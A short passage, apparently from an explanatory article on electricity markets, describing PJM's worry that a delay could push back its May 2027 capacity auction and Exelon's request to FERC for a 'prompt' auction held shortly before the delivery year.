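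PJM's concern about disruption is reasonable because a delay could also postpone the May 2027 auction, when the usual three years' notice is due to return.

Exelon, which owns ComEd and several other utilities in the region, has asked FERC to order a "prompt" auction, held shortly before the delivery year rather than far in advance, according to Howland's *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes* (2026). PJM would then know which data centers had opened, but developers of new plants would have to rely on long-term contracts or their own price forecasts.
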